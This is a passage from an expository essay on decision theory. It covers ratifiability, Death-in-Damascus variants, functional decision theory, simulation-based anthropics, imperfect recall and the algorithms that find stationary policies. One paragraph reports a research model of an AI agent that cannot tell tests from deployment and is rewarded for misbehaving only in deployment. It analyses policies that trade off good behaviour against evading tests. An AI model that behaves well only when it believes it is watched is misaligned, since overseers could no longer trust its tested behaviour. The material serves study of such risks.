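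The traveller gains 1 on average if he stays just this once and Death hasn't foreseen it. But if he is disposed always to stay after drawing Aleppo, and Death can read that disposition, his policy is to stay in Damascus with certainty, which returns 0 instead of 4.05. Weaker dispositions also lower his return. If he stays one time in ten after drawing Aleppo, his probability of fleeing falls to 0.405. That would raise his return by 0.045 if Death's response stayed fixed, but lowers it by about 0.04 once Death has responded.

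These losses don't refute the fourth premise, because the single switch would gain 1. They show that a traveller who always acts on this premise never makes that gain if Death can read him, because Death would have expected him to switch.

One reply is to reject the fifth premise and evaluate dispositions and acts separately. Going to Aleppo is then a poor act that results from the best disposition. Causal theorists already make a similar distinction in Newcomb's problem. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* recounts Gibbard and Harper's conclusion that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. On this view, an unratifiable optimum counts against neither the policy nor ratifiability, because expected return is used to rank dispositions and ratifiability to test whether the resulting acts are rational.

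### Commitment and reconsideration

This division may be unstable for an agent who is free to reconsider. If the traveller knows that he will stay in Damascus after drawing Aleppo, his probability of fleeing isn't 0.45, whatever coin he tosses. He can't adopt the best disposition and accept the fourth premise at every moment unless something binds him to the draw. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* similarly describes unratifiable acts as a problem in the dynamics of intentions, where the agent forms an intention and then finds that the intended act looks worse than another.

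The traveller could bind himself by agreeing, before Death reads his policy, to forfeit slightly more than 1 if he disobeys his draw. He would then always obey it, so he would never lose the forfeit. The agreement would raise his return by 0.05, the difference between the best policy and the ratifiable one. In Bell and colleagues' quadratic-penalty problem, a similar agreement would raise the return by about 24.5.

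Causal theory itself recommends such agreements if they come early enough. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that before Newcomb's predictor makes his prediction, a causal agent would eagerly bind herself to take one box, because this would cause him to fill it. Once the prediction is fixed, her preference reverses. The traveller who welcomed his agreement would later pay up to 0.45 to cancel it before drawing, and up to 1 after drawing Aleppo.

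A program that samples an action and then performs it is already committed in this sense, because it never reconsiders the choice. A full-gradient learner can therefore stay at 0.45 even though its policy isn't ratifiable. If a programmer added a final step that replaced the sampled action with whichever action was most valuable, holding the prediction fixed, the program would never flee, and its return would fall to 0 once Death had responded.

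A traveller with a ratifiable policy doesn't need to bind himself to it, because he gains nothing by departing from the option he draws. If the act of binding himself to the best policy would reduce his payoff by more than 0.05, he does better with the ratifiable one.

### Paying for an unpredictable coin

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) gives a related argument against causal theory. Travel is free, and for a small fee d the traveller can buy an unpredictable coin to decide where he goes. He has an even chance of surviving if he uses the coin, but will almost certainly die if he chooses for himself. Ahmed thinks the traveller should obviously buy the coin.

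Causal decision theory never recommends using the coin. In the calculation that Lu reproduces, survival is worth 10. If x is the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying in Damascus is worth 10x and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x). These values average 5, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, but the coin is worth only 5 − d.

Schwarz's reply, *Dicing with death*, separates four cases by whether Death can foresee how the coin lands and whether he can foresee the tie-break (whatever settles an undecided traveller's choice).

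| What Death can foresee | Average for the undecided causal agent | Average for the evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Only the third case favours Ahmed, and Schwarz doubts that causal theory recommends indecision there. An undecided traveller who knows that Death has foreseen the tie-break is certain to die, so any definite choice looks better than remaining undecided. But no definite choice is stable either. Once he is sure that he will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo gives him the same chance of survival without the fee. Schwarz concludes that causal theory may recommend nothing here. He adds that buying the coin seems less obviously rational if the traveller has to give up both arms for it, although evidential theory would still recommend buying it.

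Lu questions the story itself, which doesn't explain how Death can foresee everything about the traveller's choice but nothing about the coin. Lu considers several explanations and finds that they make it less clear that the traveller should buy.

Solomon objects that the coin only replaces uncertainty with chance. A traveller who goes to Aleppo is either certain to die or certain to live, but he doesn't know which. The coin gives him an even chance in both cases, so it helps him in one and harms him in the other. This objection is good if he still thinks the two cases equally likely after choosing Aleppo. But in Ahmed's story, choosing Aleppo should make him almost certain that Death is there, so the objection doesn't answer the original case.

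### Judging the procedure

Soares and Levinstein agree with Ahmed that the traveller should buy the coin, and they propose *functional decision theory* to explain why. Under this theory, an agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different output. An accurate predictor has in effect run the same procedure, so the prediction would be different too. Soares and Levinstein can accept that the traveller's act doesn't cause the prediction, but they reject the fourth premise because it compares acts as if the prediction would be the same whatever his procedure produced.

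The theory's advice depends on what the predictor can foresee. If Death foresees the act and fleeing costs $1, the agent stays at home, since she will die either way and staying saves the dollar. If Death only samples from her probabilities, her best output is the mixture with the highest return, which is the policy that full-gradient ascent finds in the costly-flight problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that such agents need neither ratification nor binding commitments. The traveller can stay at the optimum without a commitment only if he keeps judging his habits by their average return over both draws, even after he knows which one he has made. Suppose he has drawn Aleppo and considers only how a habit of switching would affect him on such occasions. Never switching earns 3.5 and always switching earns 0, but switching 30% of the time earns 4.34, because Death would expect him in Aleppo less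 often. The same habit lowers his return when he draws Damascus, and his overall return drops from 4.05 to about 3.69.

Critics also dispute whether success is the right measure of rationality. Arntzenius imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which people can see what is in both boxes, and the predictor rewards those who would still take only one. People who take one box end up richer, but Arntzenius considers them insane. *On Functional Decision Theory* likewise concludes that taking both visible boxes is rational in a similar case, although those who do so usually leave with less.

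Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems unfairly reward bad reasoning. For example, a predictor could pay only agents who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. They call a problem fair if the reward depends only on what the predictor expects the agent to do, and not on how the agent reaches a decision. The costly-flight problem is fair by this standard, because Death treats any two agents alike if they have the same probability of fleeing. But the problem with visible boxes is also fair, so the standard doesn't answer Arntzenius's objection.

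Functional decision theory is also incomplete. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that they have no full account of what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output. This gap matters less with a sampling predictor, because the problem specifies how Death responds to every policy.

### Predictors of acts and predictors of probabilities

Several of these arguments work only if Death foresees the act itself:

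| Argument | What Death foresees | What happens if he only samples from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harper's case for mixed acts | The probabilities | No change |
| The deliberator who pays $1 to flee and always dies | The act | She survives about half the time |
| Ahmed's coin | The act, but not the coin | Mixing for free beats buying the coin |
| Regret after drawing Aleppo at the best policy | The probabilities | No change |

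Soares and Levinstein's strongest example against causal theory, *Death on Olympus*, also depends on a predictor of acts. The traveller can go to either city for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth 1,000 in a city and −1 on Olympus. Dying is worth 0 in a city and 500 on Olympus, where the gods will talk to him. Wherever Death is, either city is better than Olympus, so causal theory forbids the climb. But if Death predicts the act, a traveller who chooses a city gets 0 and one who climbs gets 500.

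If Death samples from the policy, a traveller who tosses a fair coin between the cities also gets 500 on average. That mixture is ratifiable, and no policy does better. The example therefore shows a conflict between causal theory and success only when Death can foresee the act. The costly-flight problem still produces such a conflict when Death samples, but the ratifiable policy there gets only 0.05 less than the best policy.

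## Can an agent ratify the optimum if it might be the simulation?

The argument for ratifiability relied on the assumption that Death has already made his prediction, so nothing the traveller does can change it. But Death might predict by running a copy of the traveller and going wherever the copy goes. If the traveller can't tell whether he is the copy, his choice might determine the prediction. A traveller who follows causal decision theory must then count that possible effect, and he can endorse the policy with the highest return.

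Scott Aaronson and others have suggested this for Newcomb's problem, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) recount in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* One-boxing gains the agent $1,000,000 if she is the copy and loses her $1,000 if she is the original. If she thinks the two are equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500 on average.

### One copy and one real choice

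A Death who follows a single copy is a sampling predictor, provided the copy and the real traveller draw their actions independently from the same policy. The problem then contains two choices, the copy's and the real traveller's, and the traveller needs *self-locating beliefs* about which one he is making. *Generalized thirding* gives each position a probability proportional to the average number of times the agent occupies it. The traveller occupies each position once, so each gets probability 1/2.

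He then asks what an action would cause in each position if he followed π in the other:

- If he is real, action a meets a prediction drawn from π. Its average payoff is the action value, which is a's entry in Uπ.
- If he is the copy, a becomes the prediction, and the real traveller acts on π. The average payoff is a's entry in Uᵀπ, the prediction effect.

The average over the two positions is ½(U + Uᵀ)π, half the full gradient. When fleeing costs 2 and the traveller follows the optimal policy of fleeing with probability 0.45, the values are:

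| | If he is real | If he is the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.05 |
| Aleppo | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.05 |

A traveller who draws Aleppo no longer wants to switch, because staying would gain him 1 if he is real and lose him 1 if he is the copy, so he can stay at the optimum without a binding agreement. But he would leave the ratifiable policy of 0.40, because Aleppo is now worth 4.6 there and Damascus 3.6.

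"Ratifiable" still means ratifiable by an agent that is sure it is real. An agent that is unsure *ratifies* a policy if every action the policy plays has the highest average value across the positions the agent might be in.

The other unratifiable optima pass this test too. In the shelter problem, each city is worth 5 to both the real traveller and the copy, while the shelter is worth 6 to the real traveller and −20 to the copy, an average of −7. In Bell and colleagues' quadratic-penalty problem, the predictor can sample the policy twice, so there are two copies and one real agent. At the optimum, a₁ is worth 0.9975 to the real agent and 0.255 to each copy, while a₂ is worth −0.0025 to the real agent and 0.755 to each copy. Both actions average 0.5025 across the three.

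### Why count positions this way?

The name "thirding" comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember whether she has woken before. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads probability 1/3, because on average one in three awakenings follows heads. Halfers say 1/2, because she was certain to wake either way.

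The dispute matters when Death doesn't always run a copy. The biased Death from earlier, who waits in Aleppo with probability 0.8p, could run a copy 80% of the time and otherwise go straight to Damascus. Survival is worth 10, fleeing is free, and the best policy is to flee with probability 0.5625. At that policy the traveller could be in three positions:

| Position | Damascus | Aleppo | Thirder's probability | Halfer's probability |
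|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no copy | 0 | 10 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| Real, with a copy | 5.625 | 4.375 | 4/9 | 2/5 |
| The copy | 5.625 | 4.375 | 4/9 | 2/5 |

The thirder values both cities at 5, so he ratifies the optimum. The halfer values Aleppo at 5.5 and Damascus at 4.5, so he would reject Damascus, as would a traveller who is sure that he is real.

### The absent-minded driver

The mathematics predates its use for predictors and appears in a 1997 problem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1. If he drives past each exit with probability c, his expected return is 4c(1 − c) + c², which peaks at 4/3 when c = 2/3.

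Under that policy he reaches the first exit once and the second an average of 2/3 times, so generalized thirding assigns the exits probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. Continuing at the first exit is worth 2, because it gives him a 1/3 chance of earning 4 and a 2/3 chance of earning 1. Continuing at the second exit is worth 1. Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. Both actions therefore have an expected value of 1.6, and he is indifferent between them. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that such an agent always ratifies an optimal policy.

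In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) use an exact link between these values and the gradient. The slope of the return with respect to an action's probability equals the action's value, averaged over positions, multiplied by the number of times the agent expects to choose. This slope is 1.6 × 5/3 = 8/3 for the driver and 4.05 × 2 = 8.1 for the traveller, who chooses twice.

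The link holds for the same reason as Emmons and colleagues' result about teams. To first order, a small change in the policy affects the return only through changes in one position at a time. Causal decision theory also considers one change at a time, so it leaves out only the negligible effect of changing several positions together.

Tewolde and colleagues use this to prove that the agent ratifies a policy if and only if the policy is stationary. The theorem covers any agent that responds to its current observation without remembering earlier choices, so it applies to Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs a copy of the agent. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) states a version for several players, in which each player's policy must be stationary given the others' policies.

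### Ratifying a bad policy

Because the theorem covers every stationary policy, the agent may also ratify a very bad one. In a driver game from Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper, there are three exits, and the driver earns 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit earns about 0.89 on average. But if he plans always to leave, he knows he is at the first exit. If he continued once, he would leave at the second and still earn nothing. He therefore ratifies his plan, even though it earns 0, the lowest possible return. He would have to change two choices to do better, and he considers only one at a time.

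In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, an agent that might be the simulation ratifies all seven stationary policies. An agent sure it was real would ratify only uniform mixing, the worst of the seven. The uncertainty makes the optimal policies, such as always playing rock, ratifiable too, because switching to paper would win 1 if the agent is real but lose 10 if it is the simulation. The three saddle points also become ratifiable. Uniform mixing remains ratifiable because every action is worth −3.

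Inferior peaks also pass. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe a developer who tests an AI agent in simulation before deploying it. In one example, the developer runs up to two tests and goes ahead with each with probability 4/5. The agent can't distinguish a test from deployment. It gets 10 for misbehaving in deployment, 1 for behaving well there, and nothing if it misbehaves in a test. If g is its probability of behaving well, its return is

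(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

The agent ratifies the best policy, g ≈ 0.55, which earns about 2.43. It also ratifies always misbehaving, which earns only 2. Under that policy, behaving well just once would help only if the agent was in a test, and it would probably fail the next test, so behaving well is worth 1.8 on average, compared with 2 for misbehaving.

Evidential decision theory can avoid these traps. An evidential agent treats changing its current choice as evidence that it makes the same change wherever it observes the same thing. The beliefs that match this theory are a version of halfing called generalized double halving. If every position looks the same, the agent accepts only policies with the highest return, so the driver would not accept always leaving. With several different observations, the agent can still settle on a worse combination of responses, because it reconsiders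 its response to only one observation at a time.

### How hard is it to find a good policy?

Finding the best policy can be hard when there are many actions. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given return is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP. This holds even if the return is a quadratic function of a single set of probabilities, as it is with a sampling predictor.

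For example, suppose each action is a person's name, and the agent earns 1 if its action and the prediction name two people who know each other. By a 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the best return is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. Finding that group is NP-hard.

Finding some policy that the agent ratifies is easier, because any stationary policy will do. Gradient methods find an approximate one in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size and the precision required. If the precision must be exponentially fine, the problem is complete for CLS (continuous local search), a class that computer scientists also believe to be hard, though probably not NP-hard. Finding the best policy that the agent ratifies is again NP-hard, because the best such policy is the optimum.

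The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues tests these methods on 61 problems of three types: tests of an agent in simulation, searches for suitable candidates in which the searcher forgets the unsuitable ones, and randomly generated decision trees. The largest trees have over 20 million nodes. The commercial solver Gurobi searched for a global optimum, while the other methods looked for stationary policies. Each of those ran from 12 random starts, and the paper reports the median run.

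Gurobi finished on only 17 of the problems. Gradient descent reached a stationary policy, within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, in 72% of the problems, compared with 98% for AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes, and 90% for RM⁺, a version of *regret matching*. In 70% of the problems, RM⁺ matched the highest return that any method found, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent. RM⁺ needs no tuning and was usually much faster than gradient descent, even though gradient descent used the best of four step sizes.

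For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how far that action's gradient entry has exceeded the policy's average. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. A traveller who starts by fleeing with probability 0.2 jumps to 1, then moves to 0.286, 0.412 and 0.437 on the way to 0.45.

In all the simulation and search problems that Gurobi solved, the other methods also found an optimal policy. They did not always do so in the random problems. In one with about 42,000 nodes, gradient descent stopped at a policy worth 0.55 and RM⁺ at one worth 0.65, while Gurobi found one worth 0.69 before it ran out of time.

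Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems in which these methods do far worse. In one, the return is (x¹⁰ − 0.1)²/0.1, where x is the probability of one of two actions. The return is 8.1 at x = 1 and 0.1 at x = 0, but about 79% of random starts lead to x = 0. In another, the return is 16x²(1 − x)², which peaks at x = 1/2. Regret matching jumps straight to x = 0 or x = 1 and stays there with a return of 0. Gradient ascent reaches the peak if it starts nearby. The agent would ratify all of these stopping points.

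### What the traveller must believe and want

The optimum passes only if the traveller gives the copy's position the right weight. If he thinks he is the copy with probability x, then in the costly-flight problem he ratifies fleeing with probability

0.4 + 0.1x.

At x = 1/2 this is the optimum. If something he sees convinces him that he is real, x is zero and he returns to 0.40. A slight doubt, such as x = 0.1, moves him only to 0.41. Death must therefore give the copy the same evidence as the real traveller.

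Cooper and colleagues raise this problem with twins in a prisoner's dilemma who reason alike but wear shoes of different colours. If each twin considers only positions that match what she sees, she knows which twin she is, and under causal decision theory she should defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow each twin to give some weight to positions in which she would see something else. This preserves the mathematical result, but a twin who can see her own shoes has no ordinary reason to think she might be her sister.

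The copy must also care about what happens to the real traveller. Cooper and colleagues build this into their model with a single payoff that depends on how the whole process ends, whichever position the agent occupies. If Death switched the copy off after the prediction, a copy that cared only about its own future would gain nothing from either action. The traveller would then compare the cities only for the case where he is real, and would again settle at 0.40. If the copy cared half as much as the real traveller, he would settle at 0.433.

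A self-interested traveller who is the simulation might reasonably not care whether the real traveller survives. He wants to survive himself, and the person he can save is someone else who shares his memories. The assumption that the copy and the original have the same goal is easier to accept for a program whose objective refers to an outcome in the world, because a copy of the program has the same objective.

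### Predictors that don't run copies

A predictor that has the agent's source code might calculate the agent's probabilities and toss a weighted coin instead of running a copy. The expected return would be the same, but no copy would face the choice. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that only behaviour or function determines whether something counts as the agent. They then ask which predictors an agent can treat as if they ran copies.

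In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and her partner nothing. Theodora wakes and chooses twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

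F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

No copies appear in this story, but Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three copies of Dorothea on each awakening, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six copies and one original, and give herself a probability of 1/7 of being the original. She then ratifies three policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Expected return | Type |
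|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Inferior peak |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Global minimum |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Optimum |

An exact model of this kind exists only if the predictor's probabilities can be written as polynomials with nonnegative coefficients in the agent's probabilities. If they are merely continuous in the agent's probabilities, models with more and more copies can approximate them, and some sequence of policies that the agent ratifies in those models approaches the set of optimal policies.

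Cooper and colleagues define *generalized generalized thirding* for any differentiable response. This rule multiplies the expected number of visits to each position by the rate at which behaviour there changes in response to small changes in the agent's policy. They prove that an agent using the rule again ratifies exactly the stationary policies, including every optimum. The rule therefore covers a predictor that reads the probabilities directly, provided its response is differentiable.

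These weights are hard to interpret as beliefs, because the predictor's behaviour doesn't determine them. A Death who runs one copy and follows it behaves just like a Death who runs two and follows one of them at random. The traveller's probability of being a copy is 1/2 in the first model and 2/3 in the second, yet he ratifies the same policies in both, since each copy in the second has half the influence. The traveller can count the copies if Death really runs them, but if Death only calculates, no fact determines how many there are.

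A simpler rule fails for a predictor that reads probabilities. Under this rule, the agent imagines that, in the predictor's position, its whole policy passes directly through the predictor's response rule. Cooper and colleagues test this on a game in which the agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the predictor puts $3 in one box if it is confident that the agent will take the other. The best policy takes a box about 4.6% of the time and favours one box over the other by nearly four to one. Under the simpler rule, the agent rejects this policy because it prefers to take the less favoured box for certain. If the agent instead treats the predictor as running four copies of it, it ratifies the optimum.

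Cooper and colleagues prove that the approach fails in some problems with discontinuous predictors, where no reasonable self-locating beliefs let a causal agent ratify the optimum. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to situations that can't arise.

For example, suppose Death always goes to the likelier city. When fleeing is free, the best policy is an even mixture, and Death breaks the tie in favour of Damascus. If the traveller is Death's simulation, his choice makes no difference, because the real traveller mixes evenly and survives half the time wherever Death goes. If he is real, Death is in Damascus and fleeing is worth 10 more than staying. So however small his probability of being real, he would rather flee for certain than follow the even mixture.

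The copy and the original must also randomize independently. Suppose their random draws always match and fleeing costs 2. Death then catches the traveller every time, so the best policy is to stay in Damascus and avoid the fee, for a payoff of 0. But a causal agent imagines changing his action in one position while the other stays fixed, even though the two can never differ. If he is real, fleeing would earn him 8. If he is the copy, fleeing would send Death to Aleppo and save the man in Damascus, for a payoff of 10. He therefore rejects the optimum in both positions.
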